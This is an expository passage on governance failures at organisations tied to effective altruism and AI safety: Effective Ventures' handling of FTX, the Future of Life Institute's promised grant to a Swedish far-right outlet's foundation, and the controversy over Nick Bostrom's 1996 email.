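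The collapse first hurt researchers whose grants had not been paid. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) reported that it threatened philosophy projects supported by the fund, mainly on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects. Some Effective Ventures projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid, so they were using general funds not assigned to them. Robinson calls this embarrassing and advises nonprofits to get a donor's money in advance.

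Grantees who had already been paid faced a different risk, because a bankruptcy estate can sue to recover money that the failed company gave away. Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate in 2023, and Lightcone Infrastructure also had a dispute with the estate. When a donor fails, a charity can therefore lose the grants it was counting on and may also have to repay grants it has already spent.

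### Recusals, investigation and settlement

The British charity reported the problem to its regulator, the Charity Commission for England and Wales, on November 19, 2022. The charity set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money it held at the time. Beckstead and MacAskill withdrew from all board discussions about FTX. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month after the report.

Effective Ventures also hired an American law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that they had found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of the fraud. The charity did not publish the report, saying that publication could expose confidential sources and give up legal privilege, which keeps a client's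 communications with its lawyers out of court. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, then publicly confirmed that Robinson had described the result accurately. He added that, according to witnesses at Bankman-Fried's trial, only four people had known about the fraud, all insiders at his companies.

This is good evidence that nobody at Effective Ventures was an accomplice, but it does not settle whether leaders ignored reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board over its handling of FTX, argued in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024) that the investigation was narrow, focused mainly on the charity's legal exposure, and remained mostly unpublished.

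The two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. All the money for the settlement came either from FTX or from donors who agreed to this use of it.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the British trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse and complied with their legal duties. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of no wrongdoing. But the Commission also found weaknesses that predated the crisis:

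- Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest when they joined.
- Trustees and employees had no training on what counted as a conflict or how to raise one.
- It was unclear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for the charity or for FTX's philanthropy at any given time.
- Staff did not follow or regularly review the charity's financial procedures as its income grew.

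The Commission saw no evidence that these weaknesses had led to an unmanaged conflict of interest over FTX's money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But the charity had relied on the good sense of two people with divided loyalties.

### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the early staff were effective altruists, and so were important backers. Jaan Tallinn, now one of the main donors to AI safety, reportedly lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

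In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives confronted Bankman-Fried. They had prepared a document, later seen by TIME, which accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and resisting proper accounting. It said he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out, and when he refused, they left along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. The complaints covered dishonesty, sexual relationships with subordinates and a broken promise about who would own the firm. In an email from the time, a senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, an engineer who left Alameda, said MacAskill "basically took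 Sam's side" in a call with Mac Aulay. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing the Mintz investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond.

The charity's trustees also discussed the allegations in 2018 and took no action, according to a person with knowledge of the discussions cited in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). A spokesman declined to comment. The Centre has not explained why Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019. MacAskill continued to support him. When Elon Musk asked by text message in 2022 whether MacAskill would vouch for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

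Several things made it easy to do nothing. The accusers described a bad and dishonest boss but alleged no specific crime, and their dispute was also about money and control, so it could look like an ordinary quarrel between founders. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay after internal politics at the Centre. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in effective altruism discouraged people from speaking out, especially those who wanted to work in the movement. Bankman-Fried was also becoming very rich, and an unnamed former colleague of MacAskill's thought nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had been poor.

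Former employees also disagreed about Bankman-Fried. Ben West, who worked at Alameda for about three months, thought he was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings. But in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023), West said Alameda had paid him fairly for shares he had never formally received, and that Bankman-Fried had let him tell job candidates why they shouldn't join. Another former employee, commenting on the Future Fund team's resignation letter, described a man with a "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards", but admitted to having liked him at first and noticed no warning signs. A trustee who had interviewed all these people in 2018 would have heard a mixed but worrying account.

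### Whether professional investors' mistakes excuse the charity

FTX had audited accounts and passed checks by major investors, whose staff had far more financial expertise than a charity's trustees. West had seen Alameda's poor bookkeeping himself, but was still surprised by how bad FTX's was. In 2026 FTX's law firm, Fenwick & West, agreed to pay customers $54 million to settle claims, and the accounting firm Prager Metis almost $11.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). A commenter on Kagan's post argued that rumour mills are poor at detecting fraud, since people would act on a rumour if it contained clear evidence.

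Effective altruists have a strong defence against the charge that they should have foreseen the fraud. Prosecutors dated its start to 2019, after most of the warnings, and none of TIME's sources had expected a crime on that scale. The warnings were also weak evidence of such a fraud, because most bosses whose former staff call them dishonest are not stealing billions of dollars from customers.

This argument is a weaker defence of how leaders treated Bankman-Fried. A commenter on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) pointed out that MacAskill and the Future Fund's team knew more than investors did about his personality and the people around him. They also had easier options than proving fraud. The charity could have taken his money but kept its trustees out of his foundation, waited for grants to arrive before spending them and declined to vouch for his character. Those precautions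 make sense for any donor whose former partners accuse him of lying, even if he is probably innocent of any crime.

The charity had also promised earlier to check its donors. Semafor reported that after US prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, over weak anti-money-laundering controls at his exchange, the Centre said it was working on a due diligence policy for all donors and had hired a firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. Robinson confirms that a policy existed by 2022 but is unsure how much effort went into using it.

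### Silence on legal advice

Effective altruists value open argument, and many expected their leaders to explain what had happened. Instead, Effective Ventures required central approval for every public statement its staff and board members made about FTX. It loosened the rule in stages from late December 2022.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says he had a post ready by March 2023. Mintz's lawyers feared it would influence other witnesses, and he recalls them saying it was close to the point where they would consider resigning. He first spoke at length in podcasts released in April 2024, 17 months after the collapse.

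Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake. It may have prevented lawsuits, and a suit over one project's statement would have hurt all the others. But he thinks it seriously damaged the community's ability to understand events and contributed to a loss of trust. When the charity's managers pressed their outside lawyers, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary, but few managers had time to do this.

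Commenters replying to MacAskill disagreed sharply about reputation. Denis, who had 20 years' experience at a multinational company, defended the silence. He thought effective altruists should present themselves as victims of Bankman-Fried, because any admission that they could have done better would sound like guilt. Ryan Carey replied that the movement had contributed to the fraud by supplying FTX with staff, early funding, a flattering public image and, he argued, an ideology. Jason said outsiders would not believe a claim of innocence without evidence. He added that companies that keep quiet in a scandal usually also remove everyone close to it, guilty or not, and that effective altruism had only partly done so.

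In Coombs's terms, Denis was recommending the response to a victim crisis, while Carey was describing a preventable one. The 2018 warnings make it hard to treat Effective Ventures only as a victim. Jason also argues persuasively that Effective Ventures was fairer to its leaders than companies often are, because it did not dismiss them quickly, but that it withheld the findings that might have justified keeping them.

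### Sexual misconduct and the Community Health team

In February 2023, during the FTX inquiry, TIME published an investigation of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. TIME interviewed Julia Wise of the Centre's Community Health team, which takes complaints about people in the movement and advises on whom to admit to events. Wise said she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. That rate is hard to interpret because effective altruism has no membership list and many victims never complain.

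Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of the British charity, publicly apologised that month over one of the cases and resigned from the board. The boards of both charities hired a law firm to investigate, and Robinson says it found further evidence of misconduct. The British charity also reported a safeguarding incident involving a trustee to the Charity Commission. The Commission does not name the trustee, and the incident happened before that person joined the board. The trustees' own investigation found no wider pattern within the charity but called for clearer procedures. The Commission judged the revised policies broadly adequate but advised the charity to strengthen them.

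The charity gave staff more people to report harassment to, an anonymous form that went directly to its executives, and clearer rules on which complaints would be passed upwards. It also began asking the Community Health team about candidates for its boards, so the team's private knowledge can inform vetting. But the team's position is awkward because it belongs to the Centre and may receive complaints about the people who employ it, and because it works on behaviour in the wider community, while the Centre's HR staff deal with employees.

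### Reforms carried out and reforms refused

The Charity Commission credited the charity with strengthening its finance and legal teams, and Robinson says the reforms it mentioned were all under way without its prompting. Among them were these:

| Area | Before the collapse | By October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Volunteer boards made the decisions | A chief executive for each charity, and entirely new boards |
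| Donors | A policy that staff may not have applied actively | Background checks on anyone giving, or likely to give, more than $50,000 |
| Conflicts of interest | A policy that boards seldom discussed | Written declarations, a prompt at every vote and annual reminders |
| Finance | Some projects spent promised money | Spending rules, minimum reserves and more experienced staff |
| Whistleblowing | A policy without clear procedures | Several named contacts and anonymous routes to both boards |

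The donor threshold is higher than the $20,000 the Centre had announced after the Delo case, though the charity now also considers a donor's character and keeps a list of people whose money it will not take. At least one project has decided against approaching a donor as a result. Robinson doubts that the new checks would have caught FTX. The charity's database relies mainly on legal cases and reports of misbehaviour, so an undiscovered fraudster will usually pass. He thinks finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit.

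The new checks on board members are more thorough than anything in the published hiring processes of METR, Apollo Research or Epoch AI. Candidates declare their conflicts of interest, list any controversies that might surface about them, and name a former collaborator as a character referee. The charity contacts other people who have worked with them and reviews their social media. Project heads learn who the finalists are and can object. Asking candidates about controversies first gives them a chance to explain an old problem before someone else reports it.

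Robinson also concluded that effective altruist organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the mission. One commenter, who had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts, listed its major problems to support that view, but found that outsiders had done better in some cases and effective altruists in about as many others. This supports hiring experienced accountants, but not a general preference for outsiders.

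The largest reform was to break up the group. Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that every project would become independent, and expected this to take up to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave. A lawsuit or scandal at one could cost all of them money, and a project that relied on publicity needed different rules from one that avoided it. Rob Gledhill, later head of the British charity, said in the discussion of Robinson's announcement that the Charity Commission had not encouraged the split. Independence limits how much one project's problems can harm the others, but small organisations must now pay for their own lawyers and find their own trustees.

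Several other proposals were not adopted. The most important was a public investigation by outsiders into how leaders had dealt with Bankman-Fried. Kagan supported this, and the pseudonymous *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* set out the proposal at length. Robinson rejected it. He argued that people with something to hide would not cooperate, that those who did cooperate would want anonymity, and that an anonymised report would convince nobody. He also cited the cost, since legal fees for the Mintz investigation and related work had exceeded $750,000.

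His objection about cooperation is serious, but it applies less to the events of 2018. Several witnesses had already talked to journalists, emails existed, and no informant was needed to reveal the trustees' own decisions. An investigator could have published a short account of who received which warning and what they did next. West suggested checking every donor by default, so that nobody has to decide whether a rumour is bad enough to investigate. Effective Ventures adopted a version of this for larger gifts. Neither it nor the Centre adopted another suggestion from the forum, that nobody should hold a leadership or board position at more than one effective altruist organisation.

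### The 2026 complaint against the Centre

Robinson described the new misconduct policies on October 28, 2024. The following month, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent HR, Robinson and several others a long document of complaints. It included an account of a colleague's rape, which had happened outside work, and speculation about her mental health.

In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, the colleague, Fran (2026), wrote that at least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to the document. No manager told her about it. She learned of it from a recipient who was afraid of getting into trouble. She says that when the Community Health team tried to step in, the Centre told it to stay out of an HR matter. After nine months without action, she complained formally in August 2025.

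Outside lawyers concluded in October that the document was harassment. The Centre ordered the two employees to have no contact but expected them to keep using the same office and attending the same events, and Fran resigned. She appealed to the board, and a second outside investigator found that she had suffered sexual harassment under British equality law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Fran, the investigator found that managers had failed to recognise the harassment, and saw no sign that they had knowingly ignored it.

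Fran calls the document's author Riley, a pseudonym. She says the Centre's lawyers told her that Riley had been trying to decide whether to stay at the organisation, and that the document was not only about her. Riley left after the appeal. The Centre apologised to Fran in writing and paid her a settlement that left her free to speak publicly.

On March 3, 2026, Robinson replied to Fran on the forum. He apologised and accepted that the Centre had made serious mistakes and that he was partly responsible. He explained that managers had concentrated on Riley's complaints about a colleague, which they had to keep confidential, and had missed what else the document contained. The Centre had hired a new HR manager and begun training staff. Fran found the explanation illogical, since so many people had seen a supposedly confidential complaint. She also asked why the Centre had acted decisively only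 after she told its board that she would write about the case. Robinson had said that he would be unable to answer most questions for legal reasons.

The case reflects poorly on the earlier reforms. The Centre's policies already required managers to act on suspected harassment, and the document's author had sent it directly to some of the people designated to receive reports. Adding contacts and forms helps victims who know what has happened and want to report it, but Fran had never heard of the document, and the managers who had read it did not realise they should report it.

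## The Future of Life Institute's grant offer to a Swedish far-right outlet's foundation

In January 2023, while the Charity Commission was still investigating Effective Ventures, which had got into trouble over a donor, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) faced questions about an organisation it had promised to fund. FLI is a US nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI and nuclear war. Its president, Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist at MIT, had signed a letter promising $100,000 to a foundation set up by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish far-right news site. FLI never paid the money, and says it rejected the proposal before any journalist asked about it. People still disagree about why Tegmark signed the letter and how candidly FLI explained it.

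### The outlet and its foundation

Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine that calls Nya Dagbladet pro-Nazi, broke the story on January 13, 2023. Markus Andersson, who founded the site in 2012 and edits it, once held a leading position in a defunct far-right party. In an editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, he disputed the number of Jews killed and accused Jews of making false allegations of mass murder. Before the 2022 Swedish election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. The site also supports "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that each ethnic group should live in its own separate territory.

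The site's senior editors held the first meeting of their foundation, set up with the stated purpose of promoting independent journalism in Sweden, on August 1, 2022. They applied to register it in Dalarna County, where an official doubted that its starting funds of about $9,500 were enough. In early September Andersson answered that an American foundation had approved $100,000, and he submitted Tegmark's letter as evidence. The county replied that it could not consider money the foundation had not yet received, and asked for changes to the stated purpose. It registered the foundation on October 20.

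The letter did not secure the registration, but Andersson's use of it shows that a promise of money is useful even if no money follows, because a grantee can show it to officials, banks or other donors. The filing also made the letter a public record, which Expo obtained on request.

### The promise in August and the rejection in November

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) divides its grantmaking into seven steps.

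| Step | What happened to this proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Receive the proposal | The foundation sought money for a media project |
| 2. Evaluate and vet | FLI classed the linked newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment |
| 3. Decide to make a grant | FLI decided in favour |
| 4. Tell the applicant | Tegmark's letter of intent, August 2022 |
| 5. Do further due diligence | FLI found disqualifying material and rejected the proposal, November 2022 |
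| 6. Send a binding contract | Not reached |
| 7. Pay | Not reached |

FLI's mistake came at step 4, when it promised the money before it had finished checking the applicant. FLI describes the letter as a non-binding statement of intent, of the kind grantmakers often issue on request. But Tegmark wrote that FLI had "approved a grant" and would transfer the money promptly once the foundation had registered. He mentioned no other condition, so a reader would have assumed that only registration remained.

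The foundation met the letter's only condition on October 20, and FLI had still not paid when it rejected the proposal in November. This counts against some critics' conclusion that FLI was merely lucky and would have paid if the foundation had registered sooner. Either FLI did carry out a further check, or the foundation was slow to report its registration. FLI's older rules also support its account. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) required foreign applicants who won a grant to prove they were equivalent to a nonprofit and to supply a list of key staff and board members, which would have included Andersson.

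It is still odd to discover an applicant's politics so late. In *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, a discussion on the EA Forum, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism guessed that due diligence usually covers formalities, such as whether a funder can legally pay someone. The employee also thought that regularly promising money and then withdrawing it would cause a lot of trouble for a funder and its applicants. FLI did not say how often it rejects proposals during due diligence.

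Other funders have avoided this problem. A fund for reducing AI risk explains in *Our grantmaking process* that it completes due diligence before telling applicants they have a grant. Almost all the applications it has approved pass, so the wait rarely changes the outcome, but it saves the fund from having to withdraw an offer when one fails. Open Philanthropy told applicants to one programme that its awards depended on legal due diligence before payment. Stating that condition would have made Tegmark's letter accurate, although FLI would still have put its name to a grant for Nya Dagbladet's foundation.

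### Why the first check failed

FLI says it missed Nya Dagbladet's extremism mainly because the site played it down and because people now use labels such as "far right" so loosely that many accusations turn out to be doubtful.

The first reason has some merit. Some forum users who looked at the front page that week saw a populist site full of conspiracy theories about vaccines, but nothing openly Nazi. Others soon found the Holocaust editorial, and one commenter estimated that half an hour of searching would have revealed at least part of the problem. The second reason is weaker. If an accusation is often false, a funder should look into it, and half an hour's reading is little work when $100,000 is at stake.

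FLI's November check was also incomplete. It found an endorsement of ethnopluralism, which was enough for a rejection, but FLI says it learned of "even more disturbing material" only later, from other people.

FLI has said little about what it intended to fund. It called the proposal a media project related to its own goals and noted that the newspaper was one of few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. Andersson told the county that the money was for promoting independent journalism. Both descriptions could be true, but a grant for articles about nuclear weapons would be easier to defend than general support for the outlet.

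### From denial to regret

When Expo emailed Tegmark in mid-December, he replied: "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." Expo then showed him the letter, and he stopped answering. On December 18 Anthony Aguirre, a board member, confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to. Five days later FLI's lawyers wrote that FLI had decided this before Expo's enquiry, after detailed due diligence, but neither they nor Aguirre explained the letter.

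Tegmark's mother had died on December 15, the day Expo first made contact. FLI's treasurer was on maternity leave and its secretary was abroad for two weeks. These circumstances excuse a slow answer better than an inaccurate one. Tegmark may have meant that no approved grant existed by December, but he had used the word "approved" in the letter.

Tegmark posted FLI's first public statement on the EA Forum on January 14. He spent much of it attacking Expo. He objected to the headline's mention of Elon Musk, an FLI donor, and disputed the description "pro-Nazi" on the grounds that the Swedish government had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. He added that FLI "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum.

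The point about government money was a bad one, because Sweden subsidises newspapers of almost every political leaning and a subsidy is not an endorsement. By its own later account, FLI had also found the support for ethnopluralism two months earlier, so it was defending the reputation of an outlet it had already rejected as contrary to its values.

On January 16 Tegmark added that FLI found Nazi groups despicable and regretted not having understood the foundation sooner. FLI published its full statement on January 18, leaving out the attack on Expo. It conceded that its initial vetting was insufficient and that its due diligence had worked too late. It said it deeply regretted that it might have damaged its supporters' confidence, but it did not apologise for the letter. In Coombs's terms, FLI had moved in four days from attacking the accuser to partly trying to rebuild.

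FLI continued to deny that it had "offered" a grant, because it uses that word only for sending a contract. After VICE World News reported that FLI had revoked a "grant agreement", FLI added a note to its statement correcting this. The distinction matters legally, since FLI owed the foundation nothing, but FLI's president had still told an extremist editor in writing that the money was approved.

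### Tegmark's brother

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet repeatedly over the previous few years. The site linked to his podcast, which Expo says promotes conspiracy theories. Tegmark had appeared on the podcast and recommended it on Twitter, noting that it included views neither brother necessarily shared. Critics asked whether Tegmark had directed FLI's money to the outlet as a favour.

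Tegmark replied on the forum that his brother, Shapiro, "never worked there" and had not been paid for his articles. FLI said the proposal requested no funds for Shapiro, whose podcast carries no advertising. It also said Shapiro was shocked by the revelations and planned no further association with the newspaper. Nobody has produced evidence that he stood to gain financially.

However, a family tie can influence a decision even if no money changes hands. Tegmark signed the letter and also sat on FLI's three-person grants team. FLI did not say in its statement whether Shapiro had introduced the foundation to FLI, or whether Tegmark had withdrawn from the funding decision. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had been involved in contacts between the foundation and FLI. An introduction by a relative would be an innocent explanation for a careless first check, but it would also be a reason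 for someone else to make the decision. If Tegmark had recused himself and let a colleague sign, FLI could have answered the charge of nepotism much more easily.

### The argument on the EA Forum

Forum users argued mostly about whether the first critics had been fair. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, compiled a timeline showing that the first forum post appeared less than four hours after Expo's article. About two and a half hours after that post, Shakeel Hashim, head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in a personal capacity that he did not understand why FLI had not given a full explanation. He added that anyone who knowingly agreed to fund neo-Nazis should have no place in the community.

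Bensinger called the demand for such a fast reply absurd and thought several people owed FLI an apology. Hashim apologised for his haste but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far. Another commenter pointed out that Hashim's employer had taken days to issue a statement on FTX.

Jason, one of the critics Bensinger had quoted, explained that by "stonewalling" he meant FLI's treatment of Expo over the previous month. This is the better criticism, because although FLI could not reasonably answer a forum post within hours, it had known since December that journalists were asking about the grant and had four weeks to prepare an honest account of the letter. A commenter called titotal argued that the hostile reaction to the first statement had improved the final one, which is plausible given the changes between January 14 and 18.

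One of FLI's defenders also feared that other grantmakers would turn down unusual projects with "bad optics" to avoid a public attack, even if those projects might save lives. That could well happen, but this proposal is a poor example of such a project, because FLI itself says the proposal deserved rejection.

Some critics still believed FLI was lying, because Tegmark had written in August that the grant was approved and FLI now described it as provisional. A more charitable reading is that Tegmark overstated how final the decision was to help an applicant with its paperwork. The critics also noted that they had seen no proof of the November rejection. FLI could have settled this, the most important question of fact, by publishing the message it sent to the foundation.

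In another discussion, *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, a commenter suggested that FLI's board should put Tegmark and others involved on leave during an investigation, but later told readers not to assume they still held this view. In its statement, FLI mentioned a review of its procedures but no outside investigation, whereas Effective Ventures had hired a law firm to examine its dealings with FTX.

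### Checks on grantees in 2026

In January 2023, FLI said it would use more internal review, with external review in appropriate cases. It also said it would gather and assess more information about an unfamiliar organisation, its personnel and its history before moving a proposal to later stages, with exceptions for obviously safe applicants such as major universities. The second change directly addresses the error, because FLI would check an unfamiliar applicant's background before promising a grant.

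Outsiders cannot easily tell whether FLI has kept to this. FLI's *Grantmaking work*, as of late November 2026, links to the 2023 statement but includes no due diligence procedure. Such procedures can be public, as in the MacArthur Foundation's *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026), which explains to grantees how the foundation's checks work and what to expect.

Under its published rules, FLI accepts no unsolicited requests, so applicants generally have to answer a public call or work with FLI on one of its own projects. In 2023, by contrast, it described itself as open to proposals from media organisations of every political leaning. It also refuses to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. That rule might not exclude a site like Nya Dagbladet, because Holocaust denial and racial separatism need not involve incitement. FLI would have to decide whether urging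 people to vote for a violent group broke the rule.

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which closed in February 2026, required applicants to describe their track record and submit a budget and the CVs of all senior personnel. Expert reviewers then assessed the proposals in confidence, so FLI knew who would run a project before it decided. But FLI had also used CVs and outside reviewers in 2015, so these steps may not have been a response to the affair. The published requirements did not include a declaration of personal ties to FLI's staff or a list of past controversies, which Effective Ventures now requests from candidates for its boards.

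FLI still checks foreign grantees' charitable status and any sanctions against them after approving a grant but before paying it. Doing these checks after approval is safe if FLI has already examined the people involved and tells them which checks remain.

Since the affair, FLI has continued to work with very different groups and to fund media. The 16 religious projects it chose in 2026 involve evangelical Christians, Muslim scholars and Reform Jews, among others. Its *2025 Grants* include a reporting project on AI companies, and FLI has no editorial control over the reporting. Giving journalists this independence is good practice, but it means a funder has to rely heavily on choosing the right ones.

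### Funding and influence afterwards

FLI suffered no visible financial damage. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, its budget comes from an endowment that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, created with a large, unconditional gift in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists modest grants up to 2020 and none after that, so the affair, which came later, cannot explain why they stopped.

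The episode did not keep FLI out of public debate either. In March 2023, two months after Expo's article, FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Time magazine named Tegmark one of the 100 most influential people in AI that year. FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff and offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London.

These facts are only indirect evidence about access to policymakers, since an official who quietly avoided FLI would leave no public record. FLI was also unusually well protected because it had its own money and had not paid the grant. A research nonprofit that depended on annual grants might have fared worse, particularly if its main funder preferred to avoid whole areas of work that could embarrass it.

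## Nick Bostrom's 1996 email and the Future of Humanity Institute

On January 12, 2023, the day before Expo published its article about the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the philosopher Nick Bostrom over a racist email he had written in 1996. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre that helped make AI safety an academic subject. Oxford closed FHI 15 months later. The institute had been in serious trouble since 2020, though the email probably made it harder to save.

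### Bostrom and his institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. Its researchers studied existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*, brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and so did Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI.

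Many people who now work on AI safety spent time at the institute. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano were both there before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. The institute had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Anders Sandberg, 2024). Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

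FHI also had close ties to effective altruism. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, worked there, and FHI later moved into the same office building as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre did not employ Bostrom, but outsiders could easily see him as one of its leading thinkers.

### The email and the apology

In the 1990s Bostrom belonged to the Extropians, an online mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In 1996, when he was 23, he joined a discussion there about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked blunt statements as long as they were correct, especially if they sounded repugnant. His example was the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he believed. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He added that most people would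 hear the statement as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear.

Bostrom's *Apology for an Old Email* is dated January 9, 2023. He had "caught wind" that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing messages, and he wanted to publish the worst of his own material before anyone could use it in a smear campaign. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Tom Ough identifies the searcher as Émile P. Torres, a critic who had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority.

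Bostrom called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive. He wrote that the email did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He then described what he does think:

- Unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare causes unfair differences between people, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He had given thousands of pounds to charities that address this.
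- Whether genes also contribute to differences between groups is outside his expertise, and he would leave that question to others.
- He does not support eugenics as most people understand the word, but favours giving parents wide choice over genetic screening of embryos, including for some enhancements.

Bostrom published first, a tactic known as "stealing thunder", but he probably lost some of the benefit by beginning with the motives of the people who might expose him. Near the top of its report, The Daily Beast quoted his wish to "get ahead" of them.

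### The Centre's statement and its critics

Shakeel Hashim posted the Centre's four-sentence response, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023), on the EA Forum. It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and stated that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. Hashim did not mention that the email was 26 years old or link to the email or the apology.

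Lightcone's Oliver Habryka replied that readers could not tell whether the Centre was condemning the email or the apology, and suspected that it had been vague on purpose. He also objected to an organisation announcing beliefs on behalf of a community, and denied that "all people count equally" was a core belief of effective altruism. Amber Dawn answered that the phrase means one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's, which she considered fundamental. Forum users rated both comments highly, with scores of 177 for Habryka and 187 for Dawn.

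Others thought the Centre had been unfair to Bostrom. One user accused it of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague" when it could have said nothing. Jason, who had also criticised FLI, replied that leaders should expect more scrutiny than other people. Another commenter noted that the Centre had added little to what Bostrom had already said about himself.

On January 20 Hashim apologised for how he had handled the statement. He had written it as a quote for journalists and now thought it was a mistake to post it on the forum in that form. He explained that the statement referred to the email rather than the apology, and that he had not meant to imply that Bostrom thought people count unequally. He was still glad that the Centre had said something.

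A former member of FHI told Ough that the apology was "insensitive", and Ough reports that some of the institute's staff also disapproved of it. Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Vice linked the affair to earlier criticism of Bostrom's academic writing about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's abilities may decline if less able people have more children.

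### Oxford's investigation

The chair of the philosophy faculty's board told students that the email had left her "appalled and upset", according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI.

On August 10, 2023, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it judged his apology sincere. Bostrom added an excerpt of what it told him to the web page carrying the apology, and Ough quotes part of that excerpt. It is good evidence in his favour, since the investigators worked for an employer that had no obvious reason to protect him. But the excerpt has a gap in the middle and does not describe the investigators' evidence. In it, the university also praises Bostrom for acknowledging the distress he had caused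 and for beginning a process of "self-education", so it may not have thought him blameless.

### How much an old email shows

Bostrom's defenders pointed out that this was one email, written when he was a student, to an unmoderated list where people often tried to be provocative. His critics answered that he was an adult at 23, and that he had stated a considered belief rather than lost his temper.

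Both points are fair, but by 2023 neither mattered much for judging his present views. An old statement is most informative about someone who has said and done little since. Bostrom had published for more than two decades and run an institute for 17 years, so anyone who wanted to know whether he was prejudiced could read his later work and ask the people he had hired or turned down. For this reason, the argument about "dysgenic pressures" is more useful than the one about the email, whichever side is right. On hiring, Sandberg claims that the faculty's insistence on conventional academic credentials sometimes stopped FHI from employing people from under-represented groups. He is a friend and colleague of Bostrom's, but his claim is about conduct, and Oxford could check it.

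The email could do harm even if it revealed nothing about Bostrom as he was in 2023. A Black student deciding whether to apply to FHI would reasonably want to know what its director believed, and would not have access to the investigators' evidence. That gave Bostrom and Oxford a reason to respond, but did not justify assuming that he was unfit to lead. Similar arguments later arose over the past political views of an evaluator's leader and over speakers at a conference popular with AI safety researchers.

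Vetting might have found the email, because it was in an archive that a critic was able to search. In 2005, Oxford had little reason to read a junior philosopher's old messages. It could more easily have asked Bostrom whether anything in his past might cause controversy, as Effective Ventures now asks candidates for its boards. He might have remembered the email, since he says he had to apologise for it within a day.

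### The claim behind the slur

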